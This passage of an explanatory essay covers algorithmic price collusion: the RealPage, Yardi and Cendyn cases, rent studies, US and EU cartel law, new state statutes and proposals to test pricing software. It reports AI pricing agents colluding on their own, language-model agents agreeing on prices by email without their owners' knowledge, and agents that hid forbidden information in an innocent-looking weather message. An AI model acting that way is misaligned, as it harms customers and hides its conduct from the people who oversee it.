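Researchers could not find out whether competing petrol stations and Amazon sellers had bought their software from the same company. In American lawsuits about apartments and hotels, the vendors are known. RealPage and Yardi sell programs that recommend rents, and Cendyn sells one that recommends hotel room rates. Tenants and hotel guests accuse the vendors' clients of using these programs to avoid competing. If they are right, the clients coordinated through a common third party, which is called a hub-and-spoke arrangement. In the simulations, by contrast, each seller had its own program and its own records.

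### From private data to a recommended price

The Third Circuit's appeals ruling in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026) describes allegations by guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels about how Cendyn's Rainmaker software works. No court has yet established that these allegations are true. The guests allege that the software connects to each hotel's booking system and continuously receives its current prices and occupancy, including figures that competitors cannot see. It analyses these alongside the same private data from competing hotels and other information about supply and demand. Several times a day, it calculates an "optimal" rate for each hotel and loads it into that hotel's system. Staff can change the rate, but the guests allege that this takes a special override, which Cendyn wants hotels to use only in extreme circumstances, and that Cendyn scores each hotel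 on how often it overrides.

Coordination could enter at several points, most obviously in the price calculation. Suppose both sellers in the standard logit market hire the same vendor. If its program recommends the most profitable price for each client given the other's price, both end up at the competitive price of 1.473. A program that maximises their combined profit could use the same data, but would recommend 1.925 to both.

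Pooled data could also help sellers coordinate even when the program does not aim to maximize their combined profit. A landlord might advertise an apartment for $2,000 a month and offer the first month free, so that a tenant who stays a year pays an average of $1,833 a month. Competitors see only the advertised rent. A vendor that receives the lease can see the discount, and its program can immediately recommend a lower rent to the landlord's competitors. Secret discounts are a traditional way to cheat on a cartel, but they are much less appealing if competitors' software responds to them.

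A shared program that moves competitors' prices together might also underestimate how sensitive customers are to price, as Hansen, Misra and Pai's bandit sellers did. A single vendor could make that mistake for all its clients.

Shared pricing software affects customers only if clients follow its recommendations, so obstacles to overriding them matter. A client that wanted to undercut its competitors would have to reject the recommendations repeatedly, and the vendor would know it was doing so.

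Better forecasts, however, could make collusion harder. In a 2019 paper cited by the Third Circuit, Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker found that better forecasts increase each firm's temptation to undercut its rivals when customers are willing to pay high prices. Accurate forecasts alone therefore don't explain why the software's clients would stop competing.

### The case against RealPage

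In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in federal court in North Carolina. They later added several of the country's largest landlords to the case. According to the complaint, competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their leases, including the rents tenants actually paid, and each knew the others were doing the same. RealPage then used the combined data to recommend rents to all of them.

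The complaint also described how RealPage encouraged landlords to follow its advice. Landlords could let the software accept recommendations automatically, and RealPage's advisers discussed rejected recommendations with property managers. Some of the program's built-in limits made it easier to raise rents than to lower them. The government also alleged that landlords exchanged sensitive information directly in calls, emails and meetings for RealPage's users, which is ordinary contact between competitors and doesn't require an algorithm. RealPage denied wrongdoing and pointed out that its clients were free to reject its recommendations, some of which were for lower rents.

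The Justice Department and RealPage announced a settlement in November 2025. RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data when it calculates a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and those models may not estimate differences between areas smaller than a state. RealPage also has to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' rents, stop surveying landlords for private information, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The company did not admit wrongdoing or pay a penalty.

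Under the settlement, competing landlords can still use the same RealPage program, as long as it works from public rents and each client's own records. If rents at RealPage's clients then fall relative to those at similar buildings, pooled data or the features that were redesigned were probably keeping them up. If they don't fall, either the software was not raising rents much or landlords can coordinate without that data and those features.

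Other parts of the case continue. RealPage argued that the federal settlement left nothing for the states to sue over, and the states asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Several landlords have settled separately. LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. The District of Columbia's own lawsuit was due to go before a jury in March 2027, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that the judge has cancelled that date.

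Tenants from around the country brought the largest private case, in Tennessee. In December 2023 the judge let their main claims proceed, largely because each landlord had given RealPage its private data knowing that competitors would have to do so too. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the court has now approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. The money will compensate some tenants, but the settlements don't establish whether the software raised rents.

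The lawsuits against Yardi show how much liability can depend on whether pricing software uses competitors' private data. In December 2024 a federal judge in Seattle refused to dismiss a case in which tenants alleged that landlords gave Yardi private data in return for the chance to charge more. Yardi won a separate case in California state court without a trial, because evidence including the program's source code showed that its recommendations did not draw on competitors' confidential data. Landlords that use the same program may set similar prices even without sharing data, so tenants could have paid more in either case, but the California ruling was not based on what had happened to rents.

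### Higher rents or better forecasts

The best-known study of the effect on rents is *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, a 2024 paper by the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim. They identified which property managers had adopted pricing software and combined this with data on American apartments from 2005 to 2019.

Some of their findings support the vendors. Buildings that used the software raised rents more than other buildings in the same market when demand was strong, and lowered them more when it was weak. This is what a good forecasting tool should do, and it can benefit tenants in a recession. It also fits Harrington's model of a software developer whose product leaves average prices unchanged.

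But Calder-Wang and Kim also found higher rents where more buildings used the software, including at buildings that did not use it. Harrington's model does not predict this. Coordination would explain it, since other landlords can charge more when the software's clients raise their rents.

Rents could also have risen without coordination. Landlords may have been charging too little because their staff disliked having empty apartments. Software that corrected this would raise its clients' rents, making it profitable for nearby landlords to charge more too. Landlords may also have bought the software in cities where rents were about to rise anyway.

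Calder-Wang and Kim therefore estimated how readily tenants switch between buildings, and used this to compare two accounts of how the software's clients set rents. In one, each landlord maximises its own profit. In the other, landlords with the same software take each other's profit into account. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a landlord acting alone would charge $400 a month more than its costs, and that 6 percent of the tenants it loses after a rent increase move to buildings with the same software. A landlord acting alone ignores the profit that those buildings gain. If the clients act as one, losing a tenant is less costly, and the margin m becomes

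m = 400 + 0.06 × m, or about $426

The rent goes up by about $26. If 30 percent of lost tenants moved to other clients' buildings, it would go up by about $171. The effect of coordination should therefore be much larger where a vendor has many clients close together. (The example assumes that the first $400 stays the same as rents rise.)

Coordination fitted the actual rents better than independent pricing did, and Calder-Wang and Kim put its average effect at about $25 per apartment per month. This is better evidence than the simple comparison between markets because it allows for landlords who respond to each other's rents independently. But it depends on the estimate of how readily tenants move. If tenants are less willing to move than estimated, a landlord acting alone would charge more than the model predicts, and the difference could look like coordination.

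In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers published a higher estimate in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*. It calculated that coordination cost tenants in buildings with such software an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The estimate assumes that landlords with the same software coordinated, so it is not separate evidence that they did. The $360 million settlement is less than a tenth of the council's 2023 total, though that total also covers landlords that were not part of the lawsuit.

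### Las Vegas and Atlantic City

Two federal appeals courts have ruled in cases about Cendyn's software, and their rulings appear to disagree. Before any trial, each court had to decide whether the guests' allegations, if true, would be enough for the case to continue.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip first claimed that the hotels had agreed with each other to raise rates through Cendyn's pricing software. A trial court in Nevada dismissed this claim. On appeal, the guests argued only that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, restrained competition. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, rejected this argument in August 2025. The licences left each hotel free to reject the recommended rates, and the guests did not allege that the software passed one hotel's confidential information to another. In the court's view, competitors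 can buy advice from the same company and still compete.

The guests in Atlantic City did claim that the hotels had agreed with each other. A trial judge in New Jersey dismissed their case too, mainly because the hotels had signed up for the software at different times over 14 years, they could still set their own rates, and the guests had not alleged clearly enough that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data. The Third Circuit reversed the dismissal on July 29, 2026.

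The appeals court did not think the different starting dates mattered, because the alleged agreement consisted of the hotels' continued use of the software from 2018 on. It also rejected the argument that the hotels had the final say, since the guests alleged that the hotels accepted 90 percent of Cendyn's recommendations, and a price agreement can be illegal even if its members sometimes depart from it. On the pooling of data, the guests had alleged that each hotel knew its recommendations drew on competitors' private data. The court said that guests cannot be expected to explain how secret software works before they have had a chance to examine it.

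| | *Gibson* (Las Vegas) | *Cornish-Adebiyi* (Atlantic City) |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals court | Ninth Circuit, August 2025 | Third Circuit, July 2026 |
| Claim on appeal | The hotels' separate licences with Cendyn restrained competition | The hotels agreed with each other to fix rates through Cendyn |
| Private data | No allegation that the software shared it between hotels | The software allegedly combined data from all the hotels |
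| Recommendations | Hotels were free to reject them | Hotels allegedly accepted 90 percent and found them hard to override |
| Result | Case dismissed | Case continues |

The court found the hotels' pricing suspicious because a casino-hotel also earns money from its guests' gambling, which gives it an unusual reason to fill its rooms. For example, a hotel that lets 800 of its 1,000 rooms at $150 a night takes in $120,000. If it cuts the rate to $140 and attracts 40 more guests, its room revenue falls to $117,600. But if each extra guest loses $100 in the casino, the hotel gains $4,000 there, which is more than the $2,400 it lost on rooms. According to the guests, the Atlantic City hotels let 5 percent fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more. The judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for keeping rates high.

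Figures in the same opinion suggest a possible reason for higher room rates other than collusion. Casinos brought in about 72 percent of the industry's revenue in 2017 but 55 percent in 2019, while the share from rooms rose from 11 to 19 percent. If gambling was becoming less important, hotels had less reason to sell rooms cheaply. But higher room rates would also have raised the rooms' share, so these figures are not conclusive. The hotels will be able to make such arguments later in the case, when the guests will need evidence and not just plausible allegations. Baker McKenzie's *United States Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Case* (2026) stresses that the court did not decide how the software works or whether anyone broke the law.

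Lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls the second a break from the first. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) describes a potential conflict that could bring the question to the Supreme Court. Holland & Knight (2026) instead sees an emerging consensus that claims of an agreement between competitors can survive if the plaintiffs allege that the software pooled private data, and fail if they don't.

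The consensus view is more convincing because the two courts answered different questions about different allegations. The Third Circuit's disagreement is with the trial court in Nevada, which dismissed the claim that the Las Vegas hotels had agreed with each other. The New Jersey judge had found the two complaints substantially similar and relied on the Nevada decision. Since the guests in Las Vegas dropped that claim, the Ninth Circuit did not have to decide whether the Nevada court was right. It might still disagree with the Third Circuit if a case like the one in Atlantic City came before it.

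The Supreme Court declined to hear the Las Vegas case on April 20, 2026, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*. The Third Circuit ruled three months later, so the justices had no conflict between appeals courts to resolve at the time.

### Why separate pricing agents are harder to challenge

The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the hotels, asked the Third Circuit whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same pricing formulas in Excel. The judges replied that the guests had alleged much more than that. The guests claimed that the hotels sent private data to a single program and followed its recommendations, believing that competitors would do the same. Two firms whose Q-learning agents reach high prices don't send private data to a shared program or follow its recommendations in the belief that the other firm will too.

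When competitors share a vendor, investigators can also examine a single program to find out whose profit it maximises and which data it uses, as the California court could with Yardi's. If the program causes harm, a court can order changes to it. The terms of RealPage's settlement would not prevent collusion between two Q-learning agents, because neither has private data from the other to give up. The audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggests that inspecting the agents one at a time might not help either.

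People also play a larger part in the apartment and hotel cases. Software that only recommends prices is not a pricing agent, because a manager can refuse each recommendation. A court can therefore examine the managers' decisions, including what they knew about their competitors' data when they accepted a recommendation. Automatic acceptance removes most of these decisions, but somebody still chose the vendor and agreed to send it private records. By contrast, the owner of an independent pricing agent may not even know that the competitor uses software.

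Sellers that take pricing advice from copies of the same language model fall in between. The model need not receive any competitor's private data or be set up to maximise the sellers' combined profit, but Lee's simulations suggest that prices can still be high. If courts follow the approach Holland & Knight describe, customers who sued these sellers would probably lose at the first stage, because they could not allege that anyone had pooled private data.

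## Cartel law and the need for an agreement

Cartel law mostly regulates how sellers arrive at a price rather than how high the price is. Two shops break the law if they agree to charge even slightly more than they otherwise would, but usually not if they independently charge the monopoly price. This is why the apartment and hotel cases depended so much on pooled data and on what each client knew about the others. If two firms use pricing agents that have no connection with each other, their customers may pay just as much as they would under an agreement, without having a legal claim against anyone.

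### Software that carries out a deal

In the simplest cases, people make the agreement and software carries it out. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged David Topkins, an executive at an online poster seller, with fixing prices on Amazon Marketplace. He had agreed on prices with competitors and then written code to set them. The case ended in a plea agreement. Courts have still not tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools*.

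A year later the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that two poster sellers on Amazon's British site, Trod and GB eye, had agreed not to undercut each other and had used repricing software to carry out the agreement. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) notes that they also stayed in contact while the agreement ran. An ordinary undercutting rule would have broken the agreement, so the software had to make an exception for the other seller. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) describes this kind of conduct as "unambiguously illegal".

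The competition lawyers Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke distinguish four ways in which algorithms can lead to collusion:

| Scenario | What the software does | Example | Is there an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | Carries out a deal that people have made | The poster sellers | Yes, between people |
| Hub and spoke | Sets or recommends prices for several competitors, or pools their data | The Atlantic City hotels, if the guests are right | Depends on what each firm knew and accepted |
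| Predictable agent | Reacts to competitors in a way they can anticipate | Resetting rules on Amazon | Usually not |
| Digital eye | Learns by itself that high prices pay | Q-learning sellers | None between people |

### The American rule

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade. All three require an agreement between at least two parties, which the Supreme Court described in 1946 as a "meeting of minds". Under the per se rule, when competitors agree on prices, a court doesn't need to ask whether the agreement hurt customers.

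Competitors often charge similar prices without agreeing to, which lawyers call parallel conduct. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct alone does not prove an agreement. In *Brooke Group* (1993), it described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a judge must dismiss a complaint that only describes parallel conduct and asserts an agreement, before the customers who are suing can demand the firms' internal documents. This is a serious obstacle in a case about pricing software, because the firms and their vendors hold nearly all the evidence.

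Customers who sue therefore look for "plus factors", facts that make an agreement more likely than independent decisions. In a 2004 case about flat glass, the Third Circuit listed a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as meetings or assurances. The court added that the first two are weak evidence of an agreement in a market with few sellers. Those sellers always have a motive to keep prices high, and each may sensibly refuse to cut its price if it expects the others to match the cut.

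### The European rule and a cap on discounts

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between firms and also "concerted practices", in which firms coordinate without reaching an agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation. A concerted practice requires some form of concertation between the firms, later conduct in the market, and a causal link between the two. Courts presume the link if a firm stays in the market after learning a competitor's plans.

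EU competition law prohibits much that an ordinary person wouldn't call an agreement. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission warns that a firm has probably broken the law if it sits silently through a meeting while a competitor reveals its pricing plans, or if it enters a rule such as "match this competitor's price minus 5 percent" into a pricing tool it shares with others. But firms may adapt "intelligently" to what their competitors do or seem likely to do. In its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else could plausibly explain them.

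The leading case on software concerns Eturas, a Lithuanian company whose booking system many travel agencies used on their websites. On August 25, 2009, Eturas's director emailed at least one agency and asked it to vote on reducing the online discount from 4 percent to between 1 and 3 percent. Two days later, at 12:20 pm, the system's administrator sent at least two agencies a message through its internal mailbox. From 2 pm, the system would automatically cut any discount above 3 percent. An agency had to take extra technical steps to give customers a larger discount. Most agencies that had offered larger discounts came down to 3 percent, according to Heinemann and Gebicka.

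The Lithuanian competition authority found that 30 agencies had taken part in a concerted practice, and fined all but the one that had reported it. Some of the others said they had never read the message. A Lithuanian court asked the Court of Justice whether it could hold them liable for not objecting.

The Court answered in January 2016 that this depended on what each agency knew. EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces the judgment. If an agency knew of the message and did nothing, a court may presume that it took part. The agency can rebut this by showing that it objected to Eturas, reported the cap to the authorities or systematically gave larger discounts. But proof that Eturas sent the message isn't enough to show that an agency knew of it, and the cap alone isn't enough to show that an unaware agency accepted the plan.

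### Two firms that have never been in touch

Suppose the two sellers in the standard logit market buy learning agents from different developers. Neither seller knows whether the other uses pricing software. Within a year both prices rise from 1.473 to 1.78, and customers sue.

In the United States, the customers could point to parallel prices and a motive, but the motive would be weak evidence because every seller would like to charge more. They could also argue that each firm passed up easy profits by not undercutting its rivals, but a firm might do that on its own if it expected them to respond. Without evidence of contact, a judge would probably dismiss the case. In the EU, the customers would also need evidence of contact, unless they could rule out every other plausible explanation. Economists' simulations would make that harder, because the firms could cite them to argue that the prices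 arose without anyone coordinating.

Even if both owners have read this research and expect prices to rise, the legal result changes little, because predicting what a competitor will do is not the same as making an agreement with that competitor. The travel agencies' knowledge mattered because they knew of a message about a common plan, and here nobody has sent one. The result might be different if one owner announced that its software follows price increases and punishes price cuts. The European Commission considers it illegal for a firm to signal publicly how it will react to competitors if the announcement doesn't clearly benefit customers.

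Suppose instead that each owner chose the software to raise prices, and an internal email praises it for ending price wars. Section 1 still requires an agreement, and two firms can want the same thing without one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could instead use section 5 of its founding act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" even when there is no agreement. In 1984 an appeals court stopped the FTC from using section 5 against practices that the makers of a petrol additive had adopted independently, but it left open the use of section 5 where a firm has an anticompetitive purpose or no legitimate business reason. The email could be evidence of such a purpose, though a firm could reply that the software also saves labour or predicts demand.

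In Europe, Article 101 also requires contact between firms, whatever their purpose. Business at OECD, which represents companies, accepts that tacit collusion may sometimes be an abuse of a collective dominant position under Article 102, the EU rule against abuse of market power. But Addleshaw Goddard calls such abuses notoriously difficult to establish. The UK has a more practical option, because the CMA can use a market investigation to act against coordination without showing that the firms reached any understanding.

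### When the agents write to each other

The case changes most if the agents exchange messages, as language models did in the vending-machine simulations. For example, A's agent might propose a minimum price and B's agent might accept it, without either owner knowing.

Under EU law, a firm is responsible for an employee who fixes prices, even if its managers did not know. The European Commission compares a pricing algorithm to an employee or an outside consultant working under the firm's "direction or control". On that view both firms would be liable. But each could cite the Eturas case and argue that it was unaware of the messages. The comparison with an employee seems more convincing, because an agent that reads a proposal and raises its price has acted on it, unlike a firm that never opened a message.

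A firm might also argue that the agent belongs to its vendor. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a firm is responsible for an independent contractor's collusion if it controlled the contractor, knew of the plan, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. As more people learn that language models form cartels when they can email competitors, firms will find it harder to claim they couldn't have foreseen the collusion.

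The American position is less clear. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech from May 2026, Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, discussed conspirators who send an autonomous agent to coordinate with others. He said that "intent travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". This covers people who knowingly use an agent to do what they couldn't lawfully do themselves, but it doesn't clearly cover an owner who asked only for profit and never learned about the emails. Such an owner might escape criminal charges and still face a civil claim. It would be hard to stay ignorant for long, since, as Glad pointed out, queries to a language model leave logs. An owner who read the logs and left the agent running would be in a much worse position.

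Messages may also be hard to recognise. The CMA describes an experiment in which AI agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather.

### Responsibility and lawfulness

Addleshaw Goddard thinks there is a credible argument that current rules don't cover predictable or self-learning agents that don't communicate directly. In 2021, the CMA was unsure whether competition authorities could object to such behaviour when firms had no contact or meeting of minds. Some lawyers call this a gap in the law, because customers in a case like Harrington's two booksellers lose as much as they would to a cartel.

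Others believe existing law is enough if firms must answer for their software. The European Commission insists that a firm can't avoid liability by arguing that an algorithm chose its prices. Glad warned companies that "the model did it" will not satisfy prosecutors.

Holding a firm responsible for its agent's conduct doesn't make that conduct illegal. Suppose a court treats A's agent exactly like an employee. An employee who watches B's prices and concludes, without contacting B, that undercutting is unprofitable has done nothing unlawful, and neither has A. Cartel law can therefore apply to firms whose agents write to each other, but not to firms whose agents only observe prices.

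A third view is that there is no gap to close, because tacit collusion should be legal. The lawyer Donald Turner argued in 1962 that courts can't sensibly forbid a firm to consider how its competitors will react, because that would mean ordering it to behave irrationally. Judge Richard Posner, who had once argued for treating tacit collusion as an agreement, defended the existing rule in a 2015 case about the price of text messages. He wrote that if tacit collusion were illegal, sellers would struggle to know what prices they could safely charge, and courts might end up regulating prices as regulators do for public utilities. In comments to American regulators in 2026, the International Center for Law & Economics asked for a rule that fits this view, requiring evidence of coordination for liability and not just parallel use of software.

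Turner's argument is weaker for software than for people. A programmer can change what a pricing agent observes and how it learns, whereas a manager can't forget what a competitor charges. Asker and colleagues programmed memoryless agents to update every profit estimate, and each agent ended up choosing the most profitable response to the other. An order to use such software would therefore not force anyone to price irrationally.

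Posner's worry is harder to answer. The audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggests that an owner who tested a Q-learning agent before using it might have no warning that it would overcharge customers. A ban would also have to distinguish such cases from the online pharmacies Brown and MacKay studied, where prices may be high only because each shop responds sensibly to the others.

### Official statements in 2025 and 2026

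The authorities have said more about shared software than about independent agents. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) reviews the record of seven large economies and finds that in some of them, firms' responsibility for autonomous algorithms is still largely unresolved because there are no precedents. In a separate paper, the OECD suggests that authorities may need to examine how a firm designed and supervised its software instead of looking only for explicit intent. It adds that AI agents acting for firms, or even independently, will make it harder to decide who is responsible.

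Emanuele Tarantino, the European Commission's chief competition economist, said in September 2025 that AI agents colluding on their own initiative require "serious reflections" (Comte, Crofts and Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist says*). By March 2026 the Commission was carrying out a large review of pricing algorithms and had found warning signs, according to Linsey McCallum, the acting head of its competition department (Crofts, 2026, *Pricing algorithms throwing up 'red flags' in EU scrutiny, McCallum says*). McCallum stressed that the Commission doesn't have to prove an agreement if firms exchanged sensitive information or engaged in a concerted practice. Neither would be easy to show for two firms that have never been in touch.

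The CMA acknowledges that autonomous agents could learn to coordinate without being told to. It offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, including algorithmic ones. It also advises firms that use language models to test their prompts and consider adding explicit instructions against collusion. Such instructions made no difference in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues.

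In *AI agents*, an opinion of July 17, 2026, France's competition authority (the Autorité de la concurrence) considered agents that shop for consumers. The opinion notes that algorithmic collusion could become a problem if these agents start negotiating prices. For now, it recommends making full use of existing rules.

In the United States, the Justice Department and the FTC are replacing their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they issued in 2000 and withdrew at the end of the Biden administration. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the agencies opened a public inquiry on February 23, 2026, and listed algorithmic pricing among the subjects that might need new guidance. Comments were due by April 24, according to DLA Piper (2026). In July, while the agencies were still working on the revision, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt*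 (2026) reported that several former officials on a panel wanted clearer rules on sharing data, particularly through a common vendor.

Glad addressed the subject again in September, after the Third Circuit had revived the Atlantic City case. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), he advised companies to know what data go into a pricing tool, where its output goes, and whether it uses competitors' private information. A firm whose agent learns only from public prices and its own sales could pass all three checks and still charge 1.78. The new guidelines may not help the firm's customers either, because they cover collaboration between competitors, and this firm has not collaborated with anyone.

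## New statutes and proposals for regulating pricing algorithms

While the federal agencies rewrite their guidelines, several American states have passed laws on pricing software. Most of these laws respond to the disputes over RealPage and Yardi, so they focus on shared programs and pooled data. They mostly don't cover two sellers whose separate learning agents reach a price of 1.78. Researchers have proposed other remedies that don't depend on finding an agreement or a shared vendor.

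### California and New York

California's law covers every industry, while the other states' laws on competitor data cover only rented homes. The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025), or AB 325, amends the state's main antitrust law. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology, used by two or more persons, that relies on competitor data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price. The data don't have to be private. AB 325 bans using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade and coercing someone else to adopt its recommendations.

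The first ban adds little, because price-fixing conspiracies were already illegal with or without software. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* doubts that the act makes any new conduct illegal. An earlier draft would also have banned algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, but lawmakers dropped that rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025).

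The ban on coercion doesn't require a conspiracy. But Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* points out that the act never defines coercion, so courts will have to define it. They may need to decide, for example, whether a vendor coerces its clients by scoring them on how often they override its prices, as the Atlantic City hotel guests accuse Cendyn of doing.

A change to the rules for complaints may matter more. Customers who sue under California's antitrust law now need only allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, not facts that tend to exclude independent action. This could help them reach the stage where firms must hand over internal documents. The customers still lose if those documents show that the firms never had any contact.

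Two sellers' separate Q-learning agents may or may not count as one "methodology" that both use. Copies of the same language model fit the definition more easily. Either way, the sellers don't break the law unless they conspire or coerce someone.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) covers software with a "coordinating function", which means that it collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, analyses them and recommends rents or other lease terms. The law treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on those recommendations as having made an unlawful agreement, even if the landlord never contacted another landlord.

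The text of New York's law doesn't mention private data. HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025) considers it unsettled whether the law covers software that uses only public data. If it does, it might apply to two landlords whose separate learning agents read each other's advertised rents, because each agent would be collecting and analysing rent data from two landlords, its own and the competitor. The landlords could reply that nobody supplied their agents with data, and that an agent that sets rents by itself isn't recommending anything.

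That broad reading would also cover a landlord whose program scans competitors' advertisements to undercut them. Yet it would exclude software like Hansen, Misra and Pai's bandit algorithms, which reached high prices even though they learned only from their own profits.

### Other states and Congress

Connecticut bans software that uses competitors' nonpublic data to advise landlords on rents or on leaving homes empty, even if the landlords have not agreed on anything. Baker McKenzie's *Connecticut Passes State Antitrust Statute* (2026) notes that landlords may still use public data. Two pricing agents that learn only from advertised rents are therefore legal there.

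The New Jersey Legislature's *Forbidding the Algorithmic Inflation of Rent (FAIR) Act* (2026) comes closer to covering separate agents. Like Connecticut's law, it restricts software that processes competitors' nonpublic information. It counts information as nonpublic unless the public can get it free, so a paid database of advertised rents could qualify. The act also bans tacit agreements to raise or maintain rents, and defines a tacit agreement as "mutual consent demonstrated without verbal or written communication". A pattern of conduct can be enough to show consent.

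Suppose two landlords each know that the other's software has stopped undercutting, and both leave their own software running because rents are high. Tenants could argue that this is mutual consent. The argument would be much weaker if neither landlord knew that the other had any software, as with Harrington's booksellers. Courts have not yet interpreted the definition, because the act does not take effect until July 2027.

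Other states have moved more slowly. The National Law Review reports that Colorado's governor vetoed a bill the legislature passed in 2025. According to DLA Piper (2026), bills on rental algorithms in Massachusetts and Pennsylvania were still pending in August 2026. Critics such as Terziev and Gulker (2026) argue in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* that fragmented and vague laws leave companies unsure what they may do.

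In September 2026, California passed a second antitrust law, which lets public prosecutors act against monopolisation by a single firm. An earlier version would also have banned unilateral restraints of trade, which might have let prosecutors challenge one seller's software without proving an agreement. The Senate removed that ban and required proof of "substantial market power", according to *California Enacts COMPETE Act, Extending Reach of State Antitrust Enforcement* (2026).

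In Congress, Senator Amy Klobuchar and eight colleagues introduced the *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025*. It would ban pricing algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data or that developers trained on such data. If another firm in the same market used the same algorithm, courts would presume an agreement. The ban would not cover separate agents that learn from public prices, but the Justice Department or the FTC could demand a report on any pricing algorithm. The firm would have 30 days to explain the algorithm's rules, list its data and state whether a person reviews its prices. A senior officer would have to certify the report under penalty of perjury.

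From such reports, an authority would at least learn which sellers use learning software, which researchers had to infer for the German petrol stations. Firms with annual revenue of $5 million or more would also have to tell customers, before they buy, when an algorithm sets or recommends the price. The bill would require the FTC to study how common pricing algorithms are. PolicySoup's *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in committee.

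| Law | Covers | Must there be an agreement? | Does it reach two sellers with separate learning agents? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 325 | All industries | Yes, except in cases of coercion | Only if they conspire or coerce | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, section 340-b | Rented homes | Following the software's advice counts as one | Arguable if the agents read competitors' rents | In force since December 2025 |
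| Connecticut, HB 8002 | Rented homes | No | Not if they use only public data | In force since January 2026 |
| New Jersey, FAIR Act | Rented homes | Not for processing private data | Perhaps, if the owners knowingly go along with each other | In force from July 2027 |
| US Senate, S. 232 | All industries | No | Not the ban, if they use only public data, but they would have to report on request and, if large enough, inform customers | In committee |

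Many other state laws on "algorithmic pricing" address a different harm, in which a seller uses personal data to charge one customer more than another. Maryland has restricted this for large food shops and delivery services since October 2026. The New York City Council approved a broader ban in November, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*. These laws don't affect two agents that charge every customer 1.78, because the agents don't need personal data to do that.

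### Testing software for banned properties

Harrington proposes banning certain pricing algorithms outright instead of looking for an agreement. When people collude tacitly, their reward-punishment scheme exists only in their heads, so courts look for the communication that set it up. A pricing program, by contrast, is a file that an authority can copy and test by feeding it a series of competitors' prices and recording what it charges in response.

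The first step is to decide which properties of pricing algorithms to ban. Harrington suggests running learning algorithms in simulated markets until some reach high prices and others reach competitive ones. Researchers would look for properties that are common in the algorithms that reached high prices and rare in the others. They would then repeat the simulations with those properties banned, to check that prices fall and that the algorithms can still respond sensibly to changes in cost and demand.

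One obvious ban, on cutting a price after a competitor does, would also outlaw the price matching that customers benefit from. In the 2020 experiment, agents that had settled at 1.78 responded to a forced cut by charging about 1.54. Under the logit formula, about 1.54 is also the most profitable one-period response to a competitor charging 1.62, so someone who tested an agent with a price of 1.62 couldn't tell punishment from ordinary competition.

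An algorithm's response to a rival's price rise is a better test. When a rival raised its price to 1.925, the agents that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited charged about 1.51, although the most profitable response was about 1.66. A competitive seller has no reason to charge less than the most profitable price. But the same agents priced close to the competitive level with new partners, so a ban on algorithms that respond this way could also cover software that does no harm where its owner uses it.

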